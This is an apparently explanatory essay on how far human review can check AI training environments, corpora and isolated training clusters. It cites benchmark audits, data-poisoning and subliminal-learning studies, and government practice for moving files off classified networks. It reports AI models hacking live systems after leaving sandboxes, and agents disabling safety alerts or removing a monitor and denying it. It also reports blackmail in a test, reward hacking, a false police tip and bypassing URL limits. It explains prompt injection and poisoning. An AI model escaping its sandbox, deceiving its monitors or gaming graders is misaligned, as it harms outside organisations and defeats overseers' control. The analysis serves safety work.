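A person can read an RL environment in full, as they can a problem in a benchmark, a test set that developers use to measure models. They have mostly the same parts. A coding benchmark gives the model a faulty program and runs tests on the model's fix. A coding RL environment does the same, then uses the result to train the model. Developers often build both from the same kind of source, such as bug reports and fixes in public code repositories. Outsiders can't inspect most of the companies' environments, but researchers have audited public benchmarks in detail.

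SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI released in 2024. To create it, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three people reviewing each one, and discarded 68.3 percent of them. The most common complaint, which applied to 61.1 percent of the problems, was that the tests might reject valid solutions.

In February 2026 OpenAI published another audit, of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. So at least 16 percent of the full set was still faulty after three people had checked every problem.

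Those three people may still have done well. They flagged the tests in about 1,040 problems. If the 538 problems that passed the screening had flawed tests at the rate later found in the 500, the screeners missed about 88 and caught 92 percent of the problems with flawed tests. That estimate is probably too generous, since the later audit covered only 138 problems and some of the original flags may have been false alarms. Even at that catch rate, about one in six of the remaining problems would have flawed tests, because well over half of the original problems did. The quality of a reviewed set therefore depends on the original material as well as the reviewers.

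FrontierMath is a similar case. Expert mathematicians wrote its hundreds of problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them before Epoch AI used them to test models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. These may not all have been wrong answers, but they remained after expert review.

Stronger models make such faults easier to find. If a capable model keeps failing a problem, either the problem is very hard or its test is wrong, and a person can read the attempts to find out which. OpenAI chose the 138 problems this way. The opposite fault, a test that accepts bad solutions, is just as serious in training, but this method is poor at finding it because the affected problems look easy and nobody has a reason to examine them.

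OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems during training. Developers have good reason to keep test questions out of a training corpus, because a model that has seen the answers gets a misleading score, and they know exactly what text to search for. These problems got in anyway, which suggests that developers don't fully know what their corpora contain.

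### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely, roughly in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a model tries 16 times to repair a program. It makes 15 honest attempts, 8 of which are correct. In the other attempt, it writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. A passing attempt scores 1 and a failing one scores 0. The table compares the scores under two tests, both of which the cheat passes. The first test accepts the 8 correct repairs, and the second is faulty and rejects every honest attempt.

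| | Test accepts correct repairs | Test rejects correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 8 honest, 1 cheating | 1 cheating |
| Average score | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| Cheating attempt, compared with average | +7/16 | +15/16 |
| Correct honest attempt, compared with average | +7/16 | −1/16 |

With the better test, training rewards the cheat and each of the eight correct repairs equally. With the faulty test, training rewards only the cheat, more than twice as strongly as with the better test, and discourages every correct repair. An overly strict test only lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but in training it can make cheating the only behavior that is rewarded.

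Real training environments have had such weaknesses. Anthropic knew of tricks that would let a model cheat in coding environments used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Sonnet 3.7 hadn't discovered them. Its researchers later told another model about the tricks and trained it on those environments. That model learned to cheat, and it then misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks.

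### Can people review the environments?

Human review of training data probably does the most good per hour when it is spent on RL environments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2025 that it had trained its V3.2 model with more than 1,800 environments and about 85,000 tasks. At an hour per task, 43 people could review all the tasks in a year. Frontier developers may well use several times as many by now, but hundreds of people could review those, whereas reading all the transcripts would take hundreds of thousands.

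Reviewing training environments also affects more attempts than reading transcripts does. If a model attempts each task a thousand times during training, repairing one faulty test improves a thousand attempts, while a reviewer who reads one transcript learns about only one, unless it leads her to the fault in the environment.

To review a task properly, a reviewer would have to read the instructions, run a known good solution to see whether it passes, write a different correct solution to see whether the test is too narrow, and try to pass without doing the work. She would then look at attempts that scored surprisingly well. An hour might not be enough for a complicated task, and the SWE-bench Verified result suggests that even three reviewers per task would miss many faults.

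Some training mistakes lie outside the environment. OpenAI discovered that graders had access to the model's private reasoning in some of the RL training for recent models. This is risky because the model can learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A person checking tasks one by one could easily miss such an error, since every task might be sound. They would have to check what the training software sends to the grader.

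OpenAI addressed both problems in guidance on RL training published on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express, it recommends that developers clean their training datasets with AI agents "as well as manual review and quality checks". It also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The company describes avoiding rewards for cheating as the first line of defence.

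Combining agents with people makes sense here because an agent can try to break every test and a person can judge whether what it found is really a fault. People are also needed to check agents' work on new environments, since OpenAI's agents fail most of the company's environment-building tasks. But no developer appears to have published how many environments it has, how many its staff have reviewed or how many faults they found, so outsiders can't tell whether "manual review" means that a person checks every task or occasionally looks at a few.

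Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety targets the company has completed or changed, comes closest to disclosing a result. One goal was to check a representative sample of the data and rewards used after pre-training against Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic wants the model to follow. Anthropic did this, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing it routinely. A later check of another sample also flagged nothing. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, 2026.

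This is mildly good news about the data, but it's hard to say how good without the sample size. By the rule of three, a clean random sample of 300 items would still allow faults in up to 1 percent of the data. The check was also meant to find only "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself could detect, so it could miss whatever Claude tends to overlook. A test weakened by one line might not count as egregious. Planting known flaws in the data would have shown how many of them the process could find.

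### A few hundred documents in a corpus

People would struggle to find deliberate tampering with a pre-training corpus, because very few tampered documents may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models need more of them. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

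Training on 250 poisoned documents produced the behaviour in models of every size tested, but 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet roughly the same number of poisoned documents affected both. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would become impractical as corpora grew.

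This makes random sampling less useful as corpora grow. In a corpus like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, 250 documents would be one in 1.6 million, so reviewers would need to read about 4.9 million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing one of the 250. At that corpus's average of around 900 words per document, this would take almost 160 person-years, and about 30 times as long for a corpus the size of Llama 3's. They would also have to recognise the document as part of an attack, which is hard because the web is full of odd text.

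The experiment does not show how serious the danger is for frontier models. Its largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Nobody knows whether a similar number of documents would make a frontier model do something complicated, such as weakening security code only for certain users. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past a developer's crawler, duplicate removal and quality filters, though anyone can publish far more than 250 web pages. Continued training on clean data weakened the behaviour in some of the experiments.

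An imperfect filter could still help. Removing 200 of the 250 documents would leave too few to work reliably in this experiment. But someone has to know what to filter for. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have missed these documents, which had nothing to do with biology. Looking for unnatural patterns across the whole corpus, or testing the finished model for strange reactions, may help a developer more than hiring more readers.

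### Traits that reading can't reveal

In the poisoning experiment, a person who came across the right document could have seen something odd. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where even reading everything would not help. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls, and had it write number sequences. They removed any output not in the required format, then trained a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before this training.

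The same thing happened when the researchers used a teacher trained to behave badly, even though they filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10 percent of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did. Traits also passed through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. The researchers could not reliably find the traits in the data, either by inspecting it themselves or by using AI classifiers.

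The effect seems to depend on how the two models are related. When a student starts from the same internal numbers as its teacher, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output makes it more like the teacher in general. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for a single small training step. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the number sequences contain slight statistical patterns that affect only models closely related to the one that generated them, rather than a hidden message that a more skilled reader could decode.

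Later work suggests that the effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced much of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Leaving these out of training largely stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts was often enough to suppress it. Finding the tokens to leave out requires some idea of which trait to look for, because the teacher has to be compared with a model that lacks it. Rewording is easier to apply to all the data, but the result comes from experiments with favourite animals, which is weak evidence that it would work against a misaligned teacher.

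A newly pre-trained model usually starts from different internal numbers than its predecessor, so it should be less likely to pick up misbehaviour from the predecessor's writing. The risk is greater when a developer trains one version of a model on the output of another version with the same base, which is common because it is cheap and works well. In that case, a reviewer should find out which model wrote the data and whether anyone has tested that model for misbehaviour. If the developer later discovers that the model was misaligned, it should treat everything that model wrote as suspect, including the pages that a person read and approved.

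## What does isolation block, what does it let through, and what does it cost?

Developers can't read most of what their models learn from or produce, so in 2026 they put more effort into limiting what the models could reach. They did this after a series of incidents in which models acted on outside systems and the companies often found out late.

### Why developers cut the connection

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first of these incidents to become public. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released were responsible. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to confine them to the test environment, but they got out.

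Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Someone had left the test environment connected by mistake, so the models didn't have to escape from it. According to InfoCom, the company checked more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the victims first heard of the break-ins from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

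Anthropic's earlier checks could easily have missed these cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that for most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Next Web reports that one model attacked a single company's website in four separate runs. If the first three incidents involved six runs in all, a 10 percent sample would have missed all six about half the time.

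On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got out to the internet, and the company paused frontier training for 11 days. In early October, Anthropic reported more incidents, involving live websites its models reached during evaluations and internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than its earlier ones but extended its existing internet cutoff to all internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. It plans to keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring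 are reliable.

Two weeks later, on October 23, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access. According to its statement in ETV Bharat, the company had already removed live access before the September incident, so it spent the 11 days strengthening isolation that had just failed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* and several other news reports, however, present the change as a response to that incident.

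### What the companies built

OpenAI uses virtual machines, a computing cluster with no access to the live internet, and the offline web cache. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says the company also uses simulated internet environments, which presumably let agents practise things a stored page can't support, such as submitting a form and getting a reply. According to Engadget, agents can communicate only with authorised agents.

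Moving existing work into such a system took time. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many training runs and evaluations involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August, when the company said it was moving safety and alignment work first.

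Anthropic has similar rules for cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. By default, Anthropic wants these tests to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the service that passes text to the model and returns its replies, and the keys to that service must stay outside the sandbox. Before an evaluation, the testers check the configuration and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. During the evaluation, a monitor watches for attempts to go beyond the agreed scope.

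For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It admitted it had previously relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. A single mistake in that configuration was therefore enough to expose outside systems.

Even the new arrangements aren't completely sealed. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. A cluster also needs services for logging, metrics and authentication (checking who or what is requesting access), and any service shared by many isolated machines could become a route between them. OpenAI has removed shared services it considered potentially vulnerable. Anthropic has retired some of its own shared services and now requires internal services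 to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

### How well does the barrier hold?

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its most capable hacking agents attack its research environments. TechCentral.ie reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from virtual machines and discovered ways to communicate between machines that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

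In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that is hard to use, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The barrier's safety therefore depends partly on monitoring and on somebody acting promptly on the alarm, which did not happen in September.

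The exercise is good evidence that OpenAI looked hard for weaknesses, but OpenAI ran it and reported the results itself. The exercise also used current models, and according to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI acknowledges that stronger ones may find unknown weaknesses, which is a good reason to repeat the tests. OpenAI has made the tests part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead securely. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* says the company now requires a simulated attack before every frontier training run.

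Even the strongest barrier protects against only the models behind it. Clubic also describes two incidents from early October in which OpenAI agents weakened monitoring while doing internal coding work. One agent disabled alerts to the safety team, and another removed its monitoring component and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both agents had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission. An offline web for training would not have prevented either incident, because these agents were already working inside the company.

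### Nobody has read the cached pages

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI's cache contains what the company calls "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". Indexing makes the pages searchable but doesn't show whether they are safe to read. News accounts of the cache don't mention anyone reading its pages, and a vast collection would be too large for people to read anyway. One person would need about 315 working years to read ten million pages of 900 words each.

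The cache therefore provides weak inward isolation. If a page contained something harmful when OpenAI copied it, the copy contains it too, unless a filter removed it. Nobody appears to have published a test of how models respond to harmful material in a cache like this, so most claims about the remaining risks are inferred from how a cache works.

One such risk is prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to steer an agent. For example, a page about a programming library might include invisible text that tells agents to switch off a security check. An agent that reads a stored copy of the page could follow the instruction just as it would on the live web. An instruction to send a password to an outside address should fail because the agent has no connection, but an instruction to change a file in the agent's own environment could still work.

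Poisoned text could also affect reinforcement learning, though less directly than pre-training, where a few hundred documents were enough to corrupt small models. Developers usually train the model on what it wrote, not on the pages it read, but a page can change what the model does. For example, if a stored forum post explains how to fool a certain kind of test and the model passes by following the advice, training makes similar cheating more likely, even though the model never contacted anyone outside.

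Some harmful text was not written by an attacker. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had tried to blackmail someone in a fictional test scenario. The company concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is Anthropic's belief about what the model learned from its training data, not a result about caches. But the same stories are presumably in any broad copy of the web, and they are not what a security scan is designed to remove.

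Leaked test answers are a more ordinary problem. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around its restrictions during an evaluation and copied answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a cache included the page with those answers, a model could read them without getting around any restrictions. Developers can search a fixed collection for answers they know about, but a search for exact wording will miss a translation or a paraphrase.

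A cache reduces the risks that depend on a live connection. On the live web, an attacker can watch how agents react to a page and keep changing it until an attack works. With a cache, the attacker has to plant the page before the developer copies it and can't see what happens afterwards. A cache also prevents outside people or systems from answering a model's questions, as a chatbot did in September.

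| Input | On the live web | In an offline cache |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted before the page was copied | Can reach the model | Can reach the model |
| Instructions added or changed later | Can reach the model | Can't reach it until the next update |
| Replies from outside people or chatbots | Can reach the model | Can't reach it if the isolation holds |
| Leaked test answers | Available if the model finds them | Available if copied, but easier to search for and remove |

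A cache also closes some loopholes that models have found in filters on live access. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses that some of its browsing tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models got around these limits with free services that shorten addresses, apparently to finish their tasks. A model cut off from the live web couldn't reach those services.

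Because cached pages don't change, developers could also record which ones agents open most often and have people read those first. Reading 10,000 pages of 900 words would take one person about 630 hours, or roughly four months of work. Removing a harmful page would protect every later attempt that would have opened it. This would help most if agents keep returning to the same pages, but rarely visited pages would still be unreviewed.

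### The model eventually leaves

A model keeps whatever it learned in the isolated environment when the developer deploys it. Isolation can stop a model from attacking a website during training, but the model may still attack one after release.

An experiment by Anthropic shows how this could happen. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that had rewarded cheating during earlier training or that quality reviewers had found to be open to it. They then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tested model couldn't harm a real system. It showed a tendency to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave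 to that degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

This is strong evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour, at least when a developer trains on a higher concentration of them than an ordinary training mix would contain. The result does not depend on an internet connection during training, so a developer that cuts the connection still has to find and repair its faulty graders.

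### What isolation costs

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The companies have published only some of the costs:

| Cost | Company | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | OpenAI | About 20% of the inference compute it monitors |
| Simulated attacks on the barrier | OpenAI | Hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Pause in RL training of models intended for release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
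| Pause in frontier training after September 20 | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Pause in higher-risk RL environments | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Staff moved to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers |

Inference compute is the computing power a company uses to run its models rather than train them. OpenAI would need much of its monitoring even if its agents were online, so not all of the compute used for monitoring is due to isolation. Isolated agents still need monitoring, though, because OpenAI relies on its monitors to notice an attempted escape. The 20 percent is an average, and OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between workloads.

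The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days, though they didn't stop exactly the same work. Part of the delay came from the one-off work of rebuilding the environments, and a company that had isolated its models earlier might have avoided most of the delay. The simulated attacks will keep costing money. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI has reserved a substantial amount of computing power to continue them.

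Anthropic's transfer of engineers is harder to attribute to isolation because it was part of a wider security campaign, which began in April, before the public incidents, and also addressed risks such as theft of the company's models. During the campaign, Anthropic's product teams paused most new features, and some researchers moved temporarily from training models to security and safeguards.

Isolation also makes training less like real use. Stored pages go out of date, so an agent might learn to use a version of a program that its users no longer have. The developer can update the cache more often, but each update brings in more pages that nobody has read. Monthly updates would give the model fresher information than yearly ones, but they would also give attackers twelve chances a year, instead of one, to get something copied into the cache. Neither company seems to have published measurements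 of how much stale content harms a model's skills.

A model trained mostly in simulated worlds may come to assume that the real world is another simulation. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away later evidence that the systems were real. It now recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false and may mislead the model. It is unclear whether more offline training would make this confusion worse, but developers should test for it before they release a model trained that way.

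### Should dangerous tests run online?

The loss of realism matters most for cyber evaluations because they are meant to find out what a model could do to real systems. In a test reported on August 4, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute said it had found no resulting real-world harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox.

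The case for online tests is that artificial ones can miss important behaviour. A real network has odd configurations and security staff who respond to attacks, and a test designer may leave these out. In July, OpenAI described a model that failed during internal use in ways its earlier tests had missed. Where previous models stopped at a restriction, this one often kept trying, and it looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. But this evidence mainly supports longer and more varied tests, which a developer could also run offline.

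The case against online tests is that they endanger people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic points out that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times. Even a small chance per run of attacking the wrong target then adds up to a substantial risk. If the chance were one in 10,000 per run, 5,000 runs would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such attack.

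The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the 499 signatories of an open letter from scientists on isolating AI models. According to InfoCom, the signatories want organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict. They also call for an international body to set containment standards, and for organisations to record and publish their failures.

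Anthropic's policy is close to this. Anthropic keeps cyber evaluations offline by default but accepts that some may need the internet. For tests of unreleased models, it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. This condition seems sensible but hard to meet. OpenAI needed hours to stop its model in September, and a model attacking a live system could do serious damage in that time. Until developers can show that they stop such runs promptly, they have a better case for building more realistic offline targets than for testing on the public internet.

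### Would an air gap be practical?

Steven Adler's objection to an air gap is mainly about the burden of having to move research teams to the data centres. According to another InfoCom report, he also questioned whether the safety benefits would justify that burden for a company that adopted an air gap alone.

In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer responded to people who kept telling the company to unplug its models. According to the same report, he explained that training needs access to many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. A security team therefore has to keep updating the isolation after setting it up. The engineer still considered the problem solvable.

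Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely, while the models have access only to the offline environment. This suggests that isolation doesn't have to force researchers to move, the drawback Adler described. It doesn't refute Adler, though, because he was talking about an air gap and OpenAI hasn't built one. The researchers' remote access is still a network connection, and a model or an outside attacker might find a way to use it.

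Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "airgapping". InfoCom explains the open letter's use of the term as disconnection from the internet, which a sandbox on an internal network could satisfy. Adler had in mind a physical separation that would also keep out researchers who weren't in the building. A company could therefore do what the letter asks without the drawback he warned about.

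Adler's doubt about acting alone is harder to answer. A company that isolates its models more strictly than its rivals may train them more slowly, while much of the benefit goes to the websites its models would otherwise have attacked. The common international standards that the letter proposes would spread the burden more evenly. They would also need a way to check compliance, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre's networks are closed.

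### Does isolation lighten the work of review?

Isolation can make late review much less harmful. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal. The police had flagged the message as spam and never passed it on, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If Claude had been using a stored copy of the page, no one outside would have received the false tip, even if a reviewer had still taken 72 days to read the transcript.

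A practice copy gives this protection only if the model can't also reach the real site. In another case from the same investigation, an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

Isolation doesn't reduce the number of transcripts, and it creates more to review. Someone has to check the sandbox configurations and respond when a monitor reports an escape attempt. The simulated attacks also produce transcripts. If OpenAI's September exercise generated 200 billion tokens, reading them would take more than 5,000 person-years. People don't need to read most of them, because an agent that finds a way out can demonstrate it, and an engineer can repeat the demonstration. But if an agent finds a weakness and doesn't report it, the evidence may be in those transcripts.

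Isolation can also make people wait for review. When Anthropic restarted its training after the summer pause, it kept some high-risk RL environments closed until someone could review them manually. It already knew that such review could become a bottleneck because, in the spring, its automated checks had flagged environments faster than people could judge them. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. A closed environment can't teach a model to cheat, but researchers can't use it either, so they have a reason to press for quick approval.

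Security rules may also reduce the number of people who can review. Both companies have cut back standing access, meaning permission to enter a system at any time without a new request. At Anthropic this applied to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither company has said it restricted access to transcripts, so any effect on transcript review is an inference, but it could be large. Suppose 50 reviewers can each judge 120 transcripts a week, but only 10 have permission to see those from the isolated cluster. The team can then review 1,200 of those transcripts a week instead of 6,000.

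Delays in getting access would probably affect outside reviewers most. Anthropic plans an independent review of its incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and any outside reviewer depends on the company for access to the records. Waiting a week for permission may not matter if a run is finished and safely contained, but it matters a great deal if the model is still running and has found a way out. A company can speed up access by copying transcripts to a system that more people can use, but transcripts from cyber evaluations may contain working attacks or stolen passwords, so someone would have to check them first.

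## Could people approve everything that enters or leaves an isolated system?

The strictest way to combine isolation with review is to have a person read and approve everything before it crosses the boundary. The model could work at full speed inside, and reviewers would judge only what enters and leaves. Governments have applied similar rules to their classified networks for decades, and their experience shows how well such rules work as volume grows.

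### What a hundred reviewers could read

Suppose a company hires 100 reviewers, and each reads for six hours a day at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute:

- 100 reviewers × 360 minutes × 238 words = about 8.6 million words a day
- 8.6 million words ÷ 0.75 = about 11.4 million tokens a day

An agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote about 3.5 million tokens a day, so the 100 reviewers could keep up with three such agents. Reading all 130 billion tokens from the run would take them about 11,400 days, which is 31 years without a day off or 46 years at 250 working days a year.

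Almost none of that text had to leave. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result as a written proof and a version a machine can check. If the written proof had 20,000 words, one person could read it in under an hour and a half.

Judging a proof could take years. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for about four years, then reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right. Machine checking can be much faster. In OpenAI's case it took 17 hours, including translating the proof.

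The run would still have broken the rule for inputs, because its agents could read a cached copy of the internet that nobody had reviewed. Pre-training breaks the rule by a much wider margin, since the 100 reviewers, working every day, would need about 3,600 years to read a corpus the size of Llama 3's.

A company that adopts the rule also has to decide where to put the boundary. OpenAI divided its agents into groups that could communicate only internally, then used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. If the boundary surrounds the whole run, people have to approve only the proof. If there is a boundary around each group, which might stop a bad idea from spreading, people would also have to approve the collected ideas. If there is a boundary around each agent, they would have to approve all 2.7 million messages that the agents sent. Assuming 100 words per message,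 that would take the 100 reviewers 32 days, while the run itself took less than four days.

### How officials move files off a classified network

The US Defense Department keeps much of its secret material on SIPRNet, a network separate from the public internet. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a department security checklist, requires every SIPRNet machine to block copying to discs and memory sticks by default. A responsible official must approve, by name, anyone who moves data off the network.

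Defence contractors call such a person a data transfer agent. In the *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) from DCSA, the agency that oversees contractors' security, a manager promises to have staff make these transfers "only when absolutely necessary". A security officer certifies that the agent knows the rules about what is secret.

DSS's *Trusted Download*, an older guide from the same agency under its former name, explains how to make a transfer. For most files, the procedure is roughly as follows:

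1. The agent copies the files into an empty folder, so that nothing else goes along by accident.
2. She converts each file to plain text, a web page or one of three simple image formats.
3. She reads the whole file, including comments, tracked changes, footnotes and anything behind a picture.
4. She copies the files to an unused disc, locks it against further writing, and checks that it contains only what she meant to copy.
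5. She labels the disc and records what left, who moved it and when.

This can be slow. For a presentation, she has to separate every object on every slide and move each one to see what is underneath.

The guide's rules are stricter for files that people can't read. Agents are supposed to assume that compressed archives and most executable programs are classified. If a contractor wants to move a program, someone normally reviews the source code and a machine on the other side rebuilds the program from it. This would suit a coding agent, which produces source code anyway. But a trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read, so it could never leave under this rule unless the AI developer made an exception for its main product.

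The only method DSS calls "SAFE" is to print the material, have a knowledgeable person review it, and scan the paper into the other system. This leaves behind any data hidden in the file. However, the reviewer has to read only 20 percent of a large printed document, while electronic files must be read in full. If one page of a thousand-page document contains a secret and she reads a random fifth of the pages, she has an 80 percent chance of missing it.

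### Second reviewers and automatic checks

Organisations often move data between networks with different levels of secrecy through a controlled link called a cross domain solution. Under a requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2014), software filters make every decision that can be fully automated, and a person can make the rest. The system shows the reviewer the item as it would look in the program that made it, and waits for the reviewer's decision before acting.

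CSIAC, a US Defense Department research centre, describes one such link that administrators can set for "Reliable Human Review" by one or two people. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4 percent. They miss more if both tend to overlook the same things, or if the second reviewer trusts the first. The second reading would halve the capacity of the 100 reviewers, to 5.7 million tokens a day.

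Australia's rules add a record of who approved each export. *Data transfers* (2025) requires a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Manual exports then go through signature validation and a keyword search of their text, and anything that fails a check is quarantined. Organisations must verify the complete transfer logs at least monthly. The trustworthy source can be a person or an approved service, so even these rules do not require a person to read every export.

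They require much less for material coming in. Software scans it for malicious and active content, and only what fails the scan has to wait for review. That is reasonable for an organisation most worried about losing secrets. An AI developer also has to worry about text that is harmless to a computer but teaches a model to cheat, which a malware scan would not find.

In one well-known mistake, the US military published a report in 2005 on the killing of an Italian intelligence officer in Baghdad, and readers recovered the blacked-out passages by copying and pasting the text. DSS also warns about aggregation, in which two harmless files reveal a secret when combined. Reviewers who approve one item at a time could miss this, just as they could miss an agent that spreads something harmful over several innocent-looking messages. DSS describes its procedures as tested but gives no error rates,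 so an AI developer can't use its guide to estimate how much would get past a careful reader.

Manual transfers also take time. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, Mohseni (2025) describes how the Defense Information Systems Agency gained approval for a faster link after years of "cumbersome" procedures such as burning CDs by hand.

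### Two million reviewers for one agency

Governments also have to review old secrets before releasing them. In the United States, reviewers usually read each document line by line, and if several agencies have an interest in it, they review it in turn.

In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, estimated how many employees one intelligence agency would need to review its digital records. The agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The Board equated a petabyte with 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets of text and assumed that one employee could review 10 cabinets a year. It concluded that reviewing a petabyte in a year would take two million employees.

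That estimate is somewhat too high by the Public Interest Declassification Board's own figures. Two million people could review a petabyte in a year, but the agency took a year and a half to produce one, so about 1.3 million could keep up. The conversion into filing cabinets is also rough and, according to the Board's endnotes, came from the technology website Gizmodo.

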